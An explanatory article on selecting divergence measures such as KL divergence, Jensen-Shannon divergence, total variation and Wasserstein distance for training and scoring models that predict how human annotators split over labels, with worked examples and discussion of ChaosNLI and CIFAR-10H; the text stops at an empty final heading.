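# Choosing a divergence measure for models that must match human disagreement

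## Soft labels, majority labels and the target a model must match

A divergence measure is a formula for how far one probability distribution lies from another. Machine-learning researchers need one when they want a model to predict how a group of people would divide over a question, for example what share would call a chatbot's answer unsafe or a comment hateful. Most classifiers (models that sort inputs into fixed categories) instead learn from examples that each carry one supposedly correct label, and researchers then count how often the model gives that label on new examples. This does little harm when nearly everyone agrees that a photograph shows a bird, but it does more when a third of the annotators, the people who supply the labels, would have answered differently.

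### One item, two kinds of label

Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference, a task in which an annotator reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Suppose 100 people label one pair, and 62 choose entailment, 25 neutral and 13 contradiction. Those people are the item's panel, with size m = 100.

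Standard practice keeps only the most common label, called the majority label or hard label. Here that is entailment, written as (1, 0, 0). The soft label keeps the share of annotators who chose each label, here (0.62, 0.25, 0.13).

Entropy measures how divided the panel is. For shares p it equals −Σ p log p, summed over the labels. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits, and for three labels it ranges from 0, when everyone agrees, to about 1.585, when each label gets a third of the votes. The table shows the invented example alongside three real pairs, one from Choi's *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) and two from *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) by Baan, Aziz and colleagues.

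| Second sentence of the pair | Entailment / neutral / contradiction | Majority label | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There is a man running." | 100 / 0 / 0 | entailment | 0 |
| "I discovered what nothing was when I moved out there." | 80 / 13 / 7 | entailment | 0.91 |
| (invented example) | 62 / 25 / 13 | entailment | 1.31 |
| "The woman is sewing." | 35 / 31 / 34 | entailment | 1.58 |

The majority label is the same in every row. In the last row, whose first sentence describes an elderly woman working at a loom, it would have changed if one annotator had switched from entailment to contradiction. Some items have no single most common label. Choi counts 28 ties among 3,113 sentence pairs. Entropy also loses information because it ignores which label got which share. A 13/25/62 split has the same entropy, 1.31 bits, as a 62/25/13 split.

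### From raw scores to a predicted split

A classifier computes one raw score per label, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 become 20.09, 2.72 and 1, and after division 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. This model picks the same top label as the example panel, so its answer counts as correct when measuring accuracy. But its probabilities are much too concentrated on that label, with an entropy of 0.76 bits compared with the panel's 1.31.

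That 0.844 could be the model's chance of being right or the share of people who would choose entailment, as Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*. A prediction of one third for each label could therefore mean that people are evenly divided, or that nobody should trust the prediction. A model that must match human disagreement needs to predict the share of people who would choose each label. But expected calibration error, the most common check on a model's probabilities, treats them as the chance of being right, and usually measures that against majority labels.

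The distance between the predicted split and the human one matters both during and after training. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the loss, a quantity computed on the training items. After training, researchers compute a score on items they held back, to compare finished models or to decide whether one is good enough to use. The same formula can serve as both loss and score, but a loss has to steer the model well over many small adjustments, often with few labels per item, while a score has to rank finished models correctly, and it helps if people can tell what its values mean.

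### The soft label is a sample

The target is the population split, the share each label would get if everyone in the relevant population labelled the item. Nobody observes this split. The usual assumption, which Baan, Aziz and colleagues state explicitly, is that each annotator draws a label independently from that same distribution. The soft label is then an unbiased estimate of the split, and it becomes more precise as the panel grows.

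The precision of a soft label depends heavily on m, the number of annotators. If the population splits 62/25/13, with entailment at 62%, the share choosing entailment has a standard error of about 5 percentage points in a panel of 100 and about 22 points in a panel of five. With only five annotators, another label would come first about one time in seven, and there would be a tie for first about as often.

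Adding annotators fixes only this kind of error. More labels from the same pool of online workers bring the soft label closer to what that pool thinks, which may differ from what a product's users think. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that dataset builders must first say whom the dataset should represent. They think a representative spread of opinion on each item takes dozens, if not hundreds, of annotators from that population.

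### Why people disagree

Annotators sometimes disagree because an item is ambiguous. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where either the bird or the cage could be the one talking. Annotators can also understand an item the same way but hold different values, as when two people read the same insult and only one thinks it hateful. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites work in which moral values influenced judgments of offensiveness more than geography or culture did.

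Annotators' values and experience can also differ by group, and a single label distribution may then hide two different ones. If half a panel calls an answer safe 90% of the time and the other half 30%, the soft label is 60% safe, which describes neither half. Baan, Aziz and colleagues concede that their assumption of a single distribution ignores this. How often it matters seems to depend on the task. Röttger and colleagues cite findings that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate African American English as toxic, whereas Xu and Jurgens report that demographics do not consistently explain differences on less socially charged tasks, such as natural language inference.

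Annotators also make plain errors when they misread an instruction, slip with the mouse or get tired. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Chew and colleagues use a model from survey research to separate these sources of disagreement. In its simplest form, an observed label equals the true label plus three error terms: one for the difficulty of the item, one for the annotator's stable tendencies, and one for errors specific to that occasion. A second version lets each annotator have their own true label. Telling a stable tendency from a one-time error requires knowing who gave which label, and ideally asking the same person twice, but soft labels don't include that information.

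*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether annotators would stand by their labels on a second look. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs already known to divide people, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged every reason, including their own, without seeing who had written it. They stood by 89% of their 1,933 explained labels, and the researchers found self-identified errors on 188 of the 500 items. When the researchers removed labels that were no longer defended by any annotator who had given them, the average number of different labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50. If error explained all the disagreement, the average would have fallen to about 1. The experiment may slightly overstate error, because some annotators may have rejected their own labels after being persuaded by the other three annotators' reasons,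 not because they had made a mistake.

### Which disagreement a model should reproduce

A model learns nothing about the population it is supposed to represent by copying annotators' random slips. Whether it should reproduce genuine differences of reading or opinion depends on what the dataset is for. Röttger and colleagues distinguish descriptive annotation, which surveys what people believe, from prescriptive annotation, which asks people to apply one written rule. They gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators. Average agreement was 74% in the group asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful, 94% in the group given detailed guidelines, and 73% in a control group given only a short definition.

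How a population splits over a label depends as much on the question asked as on the item. When a platform wants to enforce its content policy, a dissenting label usually means that someone misapplied the policy or that the policy is unclear. The remedy is better guidelines or training, and teaching a model to reproduce the dissent would be a mistake. When the question asks for opinions, the dataset is meant to record the dissent.

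*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) makes the best-known case for preserving annotators' disagreement. Plank prefers the term "variation" because "disagreement" implies that two views cannot both hold, when often several answers are plausible. Plank argues that annotators usually give their best judgment, and that merging their labels into one loses information in the data, in what the model learns, and in how researchers evaluate it. Most papers that propose ways to learn from variation still test their models against majority labels, Plank observes. The paper urges researchers to release every annotator's labels and to score models on the whole distribution. Plank acknowledges a gap in the argument, which is that there is no settled way to tell an error from a hard case.

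A later position paper, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) by Xu, Santosh and Plank, goes further and treats preserving variation as a value in itself. That is a moral claim, which experiments on loss functions cannot settle. The 2022 argument is easier to test because it implies that models lose something measurable when they learn from majority labels alone.

None of the measures can separate real disagreement from labeling error. If 13 people chose the label "contradiction", a divergence gives their votes the same weight whether they thought hard or clicked at random. Whoever collects the labels has to deal with error before the divergence is computed.

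### CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI

Most experiments that compare measures use two datasets with unusually large panels. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) built the first, CIFAR-10H, for *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They took the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten categories such as cat, dog and truck. Through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, they had 2,571 people sort 200 images each. An obvious image every 20 trials served as an attention check, and the researchers dropped the 14 participants who scored below 75% on these checks. This left 511,400 judgments, with an average of 51 and a minimum of 47 per image.

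The images were chosen partly for their low resolution, since people rarely mislabel sharp pictures and would have left little variation to study. The low resolution also complicates the rule about error. Each photograph shows one particular kind of thing, so anyone who calls a cat a dog is wrong. But Peterson and colleagues argue that such mistakes are informative, because a network that confuses a cat with a dog has learned more than one that confuses it with a truck. Mistakes caused by the image are worth predicting, unlike stray clicks.

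The human label distributions exist only for CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, so researchers who want to train on them have to divide those images into training and test sets. Peterson and colleagues trained on nine tenths at a time, and *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) uses an 80/20 split. These are small training sets for image recognition.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) introduced ChaosNLI in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. They collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 sentence pairs, 1,514 from the SNLI dataset and 1,599 from MNLI. A further part of ChaosNLI has 1,532 items for a different task with two options. Because they wanted to measure disagreement, they could not use agreement to check quality. Instead, they tested workers on easy items where more than 95% of an earlier panel had agreed. Workers had to get five of these right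 to begin, then pass a training round. The researchers then mixed more easy items at random among the real ones and removed anyone whose accuracy on them fell below 75%.

The 3,113 pairs are far from typical, because Nie and colleagues picked ones where only three of the five original annotators had backed the majority label. With 100 labels per pair, the majority label changed on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs, so a three-to-two vote is weak evidence of what a larger group would choose. The pairs that changed make up only 4% and 5% of the full collections they came from. Results on ChaosNLI therefore describe how models behave on contested items, while CIFAR-10H covers a whole test set, including easy images.

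In both datasets, each person gave a single answer. ChaosNLI workers were instructed to choose the best category even if they felt uncertain. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) contrasts this with CIFAR-S, another image dataset, whose annotators could give probabilities for their two most likely choices. In CIFAR-10H, a worker who thinks an image is 55% likely to show a cat and 45% likely to show a dog counts as one full vote for cat, so the soft labels record differences between people but not each person's own uncertainty. Neither dataset has much to do with values, so their lessons may not apply to ratings of harm.

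Results on ChaosNLI show that the choice of measure can change which model ranks best. Nie and colleagues trained nine language models on pairs with one label each, then compared their predictions with the split of 100 human labels for each pair. On the SNLI part, a compressed model called DistilBERT ranked first by KL divergence but last by Jensen-Shannon distance, for the same predictions on the same items. Anyone building a model to match human disagreement therefore has to choose both a measure to train it on and a measure to judge it by.

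## What each divergence penalises

DistilBERT could rank first by one measure and last by another because the formulas penalise the same mistake by different amounts. Suppose 100 people rate how harmful a chatbot's answer is, and 60 call it safe, 20 mildly harmful, 10 moderately harmful and 10 severely harmful. Three models try to predict this split.

| | Safe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
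| Panel | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Model C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Each model misplaces ten percentage points of probability. Model A moves them from safe to mild, and model B moves them from safe to severe. Model C gets safe and mild exactly right but moves all ten points from severe to moderate, so it predicts that nobody will call the answer severe.

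In the formulas below, p is the human share for a label, q is the predicted share, and Σ sums over the labels. Logarithms are natural unless stated otherwise, so results are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

### KL divergence and cross-entropy

KL divergence is Σ p log(p/q), where p is the human share of a label and q is the predicted share. For model A the sum is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3), or 0.109 − 0.081 = 0.028. The other two labels add nothing because their ratio is 1. Single terms can be negative, but the total never is, and it equals zero only when the two splits match.

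Model B scores 0.040, worse than A, because adding ten points to a 10% label doubles it, while adding them to a 20% label raises it only by half. The label's severity doesn't affect the score. B would still have scored 0.040 if it had moved the ten points to moderate, which also has a 10% share.

For model C, one term of the KL divergence is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0), which is infinite. The divergence is infinite whenever a prediction assigns zero probability to a label that someone chose. A softmax outputs an exact zero only through rounding, so a trained classifier's penalty is usually large rather than infinite. If C had given severe 1% and moderate 19%, its KL divergence would be 0.17. With severe at 0.1%, it would be 0.39, and each further tenfold cut would add about 0.23.

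Exact zeros can occur when researchers build a prediction by counting answers. *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge the urgency of medical cases, asks each model the same question five times and uses the share of answers at each urgency level. A level that the model picks 10% of the time has a 59% chance of not appearing in the five answers. Software often replaces zeros with a tiny number, which then largely determines the score. Model C would score 2.46 if that number were 10⁻¹² and 1.31 if it were 10⁻⁷.

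*Seeing the Big through the Small* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares several stand-ins for ChaosNLI's 100-person splits on 341 sentence pairs, including the split of four explained labels from the VariErr NLI experts and a blind guess of one third for each label. The experts' average KL divergence was 3.604, about ten times the blind guess's 0.364. Yet the experts were closer to the crowd by total variation (0.296 against 0.350) and slightly closer by Jensen-Shannon distance. The experts probably did so badly on KL divergence because four labels often miss an option that a tenth of the crowd would choose, and KL divergence penalises each of those gaps severely. It is a poor way to compare raw counts from small samples unless someone smooths the zeros first.

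Overconfident models have the same problem. On the two-option part of ChaosNLI, Nie and colleagues found that the language model ALBERT picked the human majority on 85% of items and beat an even guess on Jensen-Shannon distance, 0.221 against 0.321. But its KL divergence was worse, 2.96 against 0.41. They suggest that DistilBERT tends to spread its probability evenly. That would also explain why it ranked first by KL divergence on the SNLI part, where it had the lowest accuracy of the nine models.

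Cross-entropy is −Σ p log q, the usual training loss for classifiers. It equals KL divergence plus the entropy of the human split, which is 1.089 nats here, so model A scores 1.117 and model B 1.129. Because no model can change the human entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence have the same gradients in training and rank models identically on a given set of items. A perfect score is zero for KL divergence and the panel's entropy for cross-entropy.

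### Reversing the direction of KL

Reverse KL, Σ q log(q/p), swaps the roles of the two splits. Model A scores 0.030, B 0.047 and C only 0.139. The sum now weights each label by its predicted share, so a label to which the model gives zero probability adds nothing. The penalty is instead infinite when the model gives any probability to a label that nobody chose. A softmax gives every label some probability, so reverse KL is infinite on every item where some label got no votes, including every unanimous item. This makes it awkward to use with soft labels from small panels.

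Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, reject reverse KL for a different reason, incorrectly stating that for a human split of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) it is lowest when the model predicts (1, 0, 0). Reverse KL is ln(1/0.6), or 0.51, at (1, 0, 0) and zero at the human split. As *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) points out, both directions of KL have the same minimum over all possible distributions, and their minima differ only when something restricts which distributions the model can produce.

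Real models are always restricted in this way. Suppose a model cannot distinguish between two items, so it must give both the same prediction, but 90% of people call the first item safe and 50% call the second safe. Forward KL is lowest when the model predicts the ordinary average, 70% safe. Reverse KL is lowest when it predicts 75%, a more confident answer.

Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, show how the choice of divergence affects entropy in distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the probabilities of a larger one. They prove that at an optimum of forward KL, the average entropy of a model with a softmax output equals the average entropy of its targets plus the remaining KL divergence. In the two-item example, the prediction's entropy of 0.611 is the panels' average of 0.509 plus a remaining divergence of 0.102. Reverse KL usually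 lowers entropy instead, until the targets become too hard to imitate.

The proof does not depend on where the targets come from, so it covers soft labels too. A model that cannot fit its panels ends up too uncertain on average instead of overconfident, which is the safer mistake for a model meant to show disagreement. But the identity holds only on the training items, and a model that has memorised them can still be far too confident on new ones.

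### Jensen-Shannon divergence

Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids infinities by comparing each split with their midpoint, m = (p + q)/2, and averaging the two results: ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m). For model C, the midpoint assigns 5% to severe, so the term that was infinite becomes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05), or 0.069, before halving. The full scores are 0.007 for A, 0.011 for B and 0.043 for C. The maximum is ln 2, about 0.693, which occurs when the two splits have no label in common.

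JSD penalises C for missing the minority, scoring it about six times as badly as A, but the penalty is limited. A blind guess of 25% for each label scores 0.072, worse than C. KL divergence reverses the order, with 0.297 for the blind guess and infinity for C. C is plainly the better prediction for someone who wants the overall shape of opinion, but the blind guess at least assigns some probability to severe harm, which matters to someone who needs to know when people see it.

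When a prediction is close to the human split, JSD is roughly a quarter of KL divergence, as it is for A and B. Both then depend on the squared gap between the predicted and human shares of each label, divided by that label's share. The two measures differ most when a model gives almost no probability to a label that people chose.

The square root of JSD is the Jensen-Shannon distance. *A new metric for probability distributions* (Endres and Schindelin, 2003) introduced it as a metric, so it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, which means the distance between two splits is never longer than the distance through a third. JSD without the root does not obey the triangle inequality. It is 0.216 from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) and 0.216 from there to (0, 1), a total of 0.432, but 0.693 from (1, 0) directly to (0, 1).

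Papers use the abbreviation "JSD" for both the divergence and its square root, the distance. Nie and colleagues use it for the distance, as do Chen and colleagues. The Jensen-Shannon function in SciPy, a widely used software library, also returns the distance and uses natural logarithms by default. Model C's score could therefore appear as 0.043 (divergence, natural log), 0.062 (divergence, log base 2), 0.208 (distance, natural log) or 0.250 (distance, log base 2). Published values are comparable only if they report the same quantity and use the same logarithm base.

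### Total variation and the soft Brier score

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two splits. It is 0.1 for all three models, so ten of the 100 people would have to change their answers for the panel to match the prediction. It also equals the largest difference between the total shares that the two splits give to any group of labels. The Manhattan distance leaves out the half, so it is 0.2 here. Some mathematicians, including Corander, Remes and Koski (2021) in *On the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the variation distance for categorical probability distributions*, also leave out the half but call the result the variation distance.

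The soft Brier score is the sum of the squared differences, Σ (p − q)², and its square root is the Euclidean distance. All three models score 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Squaring penalises one large error more than several small ones with the same total, which can give odd results when there are many labels. *Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements* (Rizzi, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with six labels, where 30% of people choose the fifth and 70% the sixth. One prediction spreads its probability evenly over the four labels that nobody chose, and another puts all of it on the fifth. The first gets the better (lower) soft Brier score, 0.83 against 0.98, because its errors are spread over more labels. Total variation sensibly ranks the second as better, at 0.7 against 1.0.

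### Wasserstein and Cramér distances

None of the measures so far uses the fact that "severe" is further from "safe" than "mild" is. Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017) write in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* that KL divergence cannot reward a model that "gets it almost right".

Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one set of shares into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance it moves. With the four labels one step apart, matching the panel's shares to A's means moving 0.1 by one step, for a distance of 0.1. B requires moving the same amount three steps, for 0.3, and C requires moving it one step, for 0.1. On an ordered scale, the distance can be calculated by adding up each set of shares from the bottom of the scale and summing the absolute gaps between the cumulative shares. The panel's cumulative shares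 are 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, and B's are 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 1, which gives three gaps of 0.1 and a total of 0.3.

Cramér distance squares those gaps before adding them, so the scores are 0.01, 0.03 and 0.01. Both distances depend on how far apart someone decides the labels are. If severe were five steps above moderate instead of one, C's Wasserstein distance would be 0.5.

| Measure | Range (four labels) | Symmetric | Uses label order | A | B | C |
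|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0 to infinity | no | no | 0.028 | 0.040 | infinite |
| Reverse KL | 0 to infinity | no | no | 0.030 | 0.047 | 0.139 |
| JSD (nats) | 0 to 0.693 | yes | no | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.043 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0 to 0.833 | yes | no | 0.085 | 0.104 | 0.208 |
| Total variation | 0 to 1 | yes | no | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Soft Brier score | 0 to 2 | yes | no | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
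| Wasserstein distance | 0 to 3 | yes | yes | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Cramér distance | 0 to 3 | yes | yes | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Only KL divergence and cross-entropy give an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to "severe", the minority's rating. Wasserstein and Cramér distances are the most sensitive to harm levels overall, but they score C the same as A because calling severe harm moderate is a one-step mistake. Whether the infinite penalty is desirable depends on how much one trusts the minority. Ten people out of 100 are hard to dismiss, but in a panel of ten, the same 10% would be one person, who may have misclicked.

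Researchers don't always argue for their choice of measure. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), which studies whose opinions reward models favour when scoring chatbot answers, uses Jensen-Shannon and Wasserstein distances "based on their popularity" and notes that total variation would also have been sensible.

### A formal test of four measures

Rizzi and colleagues listed the properties that a score for soft labels should have, then checked four measures against them for tasks with two labels.

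| Property | Cross-entropy | Manhattan | Euclidean | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry: swapping the splits changes nothing | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Boundedness: scores stay in a finite range | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Triangle inequality | no | yes | yes | yes |
| "Transitivity": if q is closer to p than r is, then q is closer to r than p is | no | yes | yes | no |
| Sum invariance: adding a constant to both probabilities never increases the score | no | yes | yes | no |
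| A perfect match gets the best score for that item | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Fair penalisation: a smaller absolute error gets a better score | no | yes | yes | no |
| All perfect matches get the same score | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Scale sensitivity: multiplying both splits by a constant scales the score accordingly | no | yes | yes | yes |

The paper concludes that Manhattan and Euclidean distance suit two-label tasks best and that cross-entropy gives "fairly paradoxical results", but much of the table is unsound.

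With two labels, the Manhattan distance is 2 times the gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same label, and the Euclidean distance is about 1.41 times that gap, so their identical columns count as one result. The Wasserstein distance is also a constant multiple of this gap, which is why Rizzi and colleagues left it out.

Two of the complaints against cross-entropy disappear once one subtracts the human entropy, which gives KL divergence. The first is that it is unfair for a perfect prediction to score 0.693 on a 50/50 item and 0.325 on a 90/10 item. Those scores are the entropies of the two panels, and KL divergence is zero for both. The difference in entropy can mislead someone who compares average scores across datasets, but it cannot change the ranking of models on the same items. The second complaint, that cross-entropy fails on scale sensitivity, has the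 same cause. Multiplying both splits by c multiplies KL divergence by exactly c, but adds an extra −c log c term to cross-entropy.

That version of scale sensitivity is strange, because probabilities multiplied by a constant no longer add up to one. Bellemare and colleagues use the same term for a more useful property, in which the constant multiplies the positions of the outcomes. Moving the labels closer together should then shrink the distance between splits. Wasserstein distance has this property, but Manhattan distance doesn't because it ignores positions.

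The tick for boundedness also needs qualifying, because cross-entropy has no upper limit. Rizzi and colleagues note that people usually impose one by smoothing extreme predictions. For a 90/10 panel and a prediction of (1, 0), the true cross-entropy is infinite, but they report 2.7631, which is exactly what a floor of 10⁻¹² produces.

The JSD column mixes the divergence with its square root. The paper defines JSD without the root, and that formula gives 0.0360 for the same panel and prediction, but the paper prints 0.1897, which is the square root of 0.0360. SciPy's function would return 0.1897, which may be how the mix-up happened. The table marks JSD as satisfying the triangle inequality, which is true only with the square root.

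"Transitivity" can't help anyone choose between distances, because no sensible distance satisfies it. Manhattan distance fails it as well. If a panel puts 50% on the first label and two models predict 30% and 75%, the 30% prediction is closer to the panel, with a gap of 20 points against 25. The property then requires the two predictions to be less than 25 points apart, but they are 45 apart. This can happen whenever one prediction is too low and the other too high. Manhattan distance also fails on the counterexample that Rizzi and colleagues use against JSD, a 90% panel with predictions of 70% and 100%, if the two predictions are swapped.

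Fair penalisation is the important property, but its definition favours Manhattan distance from the start. It requires the prediction with the smaller absolute error to score better, and Manhattan distance ranks predictions by absolute error. For the 90/10 panel, predicting (1, 0) is off by 10 points and predicting (0.7, 0.3) is off by 20, yet both cross-entropy and JSD score (1, 0) as worse. Rizzi and colleagues count this against the two measures. But (1, 0) assigns no probability to the view held by one person in ten, so someone who wants to preserve minority views may prefer (0.7, 0.3).

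The remaining objections to KL divergence are that it has no upper limit, breaks the triangle inequality and treats the two splits differently. The asymmetry is easy to defend here, because one split is the target and the other is an attempt to match it. Chen and colleagues make this point and always put the human split first. The lack of an upper limit causes more trouble in practice, since a few confident mistakes can dominate an average over thousands of items. None of the nine properties covers whether a measure still favours the population split when each item has only a few labels, which matters more for training than most of the nine.

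The choice of measure can change competition rankings. Rizzi and colleagues re-scored the teams in a 2023 contest on predicting annotators' splits, which covered four text datasets with two labels each and used cross-entropy as its main score. Switching from cross-entropy to Manhattan distance changed the rank of 79% of teams, by an average of 2.1 places. Switching between Manhattan distance and JSD changed the rank of only 21%, by an average of 0.4 places. Switching between Manhattan and Euclidean distance moved 2% of teams, presumably because of rounding or the handling of ties, since the two distances are proportional when there are two labels and should give identical rankings. Cross-entropy clearly rewards something different, but the rankings don't show which measure found the better models. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) reports that the contest's organisers later dropped cross-entropy.

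Rizzi and colleagues found none of their candidate measures satisfactory for tasks with more than two labels. One reason is that they also required a prediction with the correct top label to always score better than one with the wrong top label. Manhattan and Euclidean distance both fail this requirement, as they should, because it brings back the majority label that soft labels were meant to replace. If 51% of a panel say safe, a model that predicts 49% is almost exactly right, but the requirement would rank it below a model that predicts 100%.

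### What a score of 0.93 means

JSD's fixed limits don't make the values between them easy to interpret, though easier reading is a common reason for choosing it. *Lost in Inference* (2024), for instance, prefers JSD to KL divergence on ChaosNLI because JSD is symmetric and has fixed limits.

Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, propose soft accuracy instead. It is the sum, across labels, of the smaller of the human share and the predicted share. This equals one minus total variation and measures the proportion of the human split that the model got right. When every panel is unanimous and every prediction puts all its probability on one label, soft accuracy is the same as ordinary accuracy.

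Soft accuracy is never higher than one minus JSD, with JSD in bits. To see why, consider a game in which a fair coin decides whether a label is drawn from the human split or from the model's prediction. Someone who sees only the label and makes the best possible guess about the coin will be wrong with a probability of half the soft accuracy. The coin starts with one bit of uncertainty, and seeing the label removes JSD bits on average, which leaves one minus JSD. The chance of a wrong guess is never more than half the remaining uncertainty, and doubling both sides gives the bound.

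The gap between the two can be large. In Kurniawan and colleagues' example, half the panel chooses the positive label and the model predicts 20%. Soft accuracy is 0.7, correctly reflecting the 30% of the panel that the model has misplaced. One minus JSD is about 0.93, which looks close to perfect. That is nearly the highest value possible here, because the inequalities in Corander and colleagues put one minus JSD between 0.70 and about 0.935 when total variation is 0.3.

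JSD makes a model's errors look too small mostly because it leaves out the square root. It behaves like a squared distance for small errors, so modest errors give tiny scores. In the same example, the Jensen-Shannon distance with base-2 logarithms is 0.27, and one minus that is 0.73, close to the soft accuracy.

In simulations with random splits, Kurniawan and colleagues found correlations of 0.92 to 0.98 between soft accuracy and one minus JSD, so the two will often rank models alike. They recommend reporting both and relying on soft accuracy where people need to interpret the number. JSD is still worth reporting because, in the harm example, it at least separates C, the model that missed the severe ratings, from the other two. One minus JSD is 0.989 for A, 0.984 for B and 0.938 for C, while soft accuracy is 0.9 for all three.

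## Recovering the population split from a few labels per item

Most datasets have far fewer labels per item than ChaosNLI's 100. Suppose 10% of the relevant population would call a chatbot's answer unsafe, and five people chosen at random label it. All five will say "safe" 59% of the time (0.9⁵), exactly one will dissent 33% of the time, and two or more will dissent 8% of the time. With five labels, the share marked "unsafe" must be a multiple of 20%, so the soft label can't match the population's 10%.

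A model can still learn the right split if it sees many similar items, because their soft labels average 10% unsafe, but whether it does depends on the loss. If the model gives all these items the same prediction, cross-entropy is lowest at 10% unsafe, Jensen-Shannon divergence at 5.7%, and total variation at 0%.

In the formulas below, p is the population split, s is the soft label, and q is the prediction.

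### Proper scoring rules

Weather forecasters face the same problem. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain then sees either rain or no rain, just as a dataset with one label per item shows only one annotator's answer. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the distribution from which the outcome is drawn. The score is strictly proper if no other report does as well. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces how researchers in meteorology, economics and psychology developed the idea in the 1970s.

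Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, extend the definition from one outcome to a sample. They call a divergence k-proper if, for samples of k observations, its expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true distribution. They prove that every divergence derived from a proper scoring rule is k-proper for every k, which includes KL divergence, the soft Brier score and Cramér distance. Wasserstein distance generally meets the definition only in the limit of an infinite sample. In one of their examples, where the true distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, a prediction with all its probability on k evenly spaced points has a lower expected Wasserstein distance than the true distribution for every k up to 25.

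The result for KL divergence holds only in the forward direction, with the human split first, although the paper prints the formula the other way round. Reverse KL does not recover the population split. If each item has one label, and zeros and ones in the soft labels are replaced by 0.01 and 0.99 to avoid infinities, the model predicts 97.5% when the true share is 90%. Replacement values closer to 0 and 1 push the prediction closer to 100%.

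### Why cross-entropy passes

Training changes a model's raw scores according to the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each score rose slightly. For raw scores z, the softmax gives log q_i = z_i − log Σ e^z. Putting this into the cross-entropy formula, and using the fact that the shares in s add up to one, gives

loss = log Σ e^z − Σ s_i z_i.

The gradient with respect to z_i is q_i − s_i, the predicted share minus the share in the soft label. Since s averages to p over random panels, the gradient averages to q_i − p_i. This is the gradient the model would get if the whole population had labelled the item, and it is zero when the prediction matches the population split.

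Suppose we train the earlier classifier, which gave entailment a probability of 0.844 when 62% of people chose it, on one annotator's label. If the annotator chose entailment, the gradient is 0.844 − 1 = −0.156. Otherwise it is 0.844. Both values are far from the gradient that the full split would give, 0.844 − 0.62 = 0.224, but their average, weighted by 62% and 38%, is equal to it.

Bellemare and colleagues call this property unbiased sample gradients. The soft Brier score also has it, because its gradient with respect to q_i is 2(q_i − s_i), which averages to 2(q_i − p_i). Converting the gradient to raw scores multiplies it by factors that depend only on q, so it remains unbiased. Cramér distance has the property too, because it uses cumulative shares, which also average to the population's values.

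All three are Bregman divergences. Each takes a convex (bowl-shaped) function and measures how far its value at s lies above its tangent at q. The function Σ s log s gives KL divergence, Σ s² gives the soft Brier score, and the sum of squared cumulative shares gives Cramér distance. *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor* (2005) proves that, under mild conditions, Bregman divergences are the only losses whose expected value the average always minimises. A loss that recovers the population split from small panels therefore has to come from this family.

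The guarantee requires labels from randomly chosen annotators, so it doesn't cover majority labels. If 10% of people would say "unsafe", the majority of a five-person panel says so only 0.9% of the time, and a model trained with cross-entropy on majority labels learns to predict 0.9% instead of 10%. If 40% would say "unsafe", the model learns to predict 32%. Training on one randomly chosen annotator's vote per item would be better than training on the majority vote of five.

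### How absolute distances erase dissent

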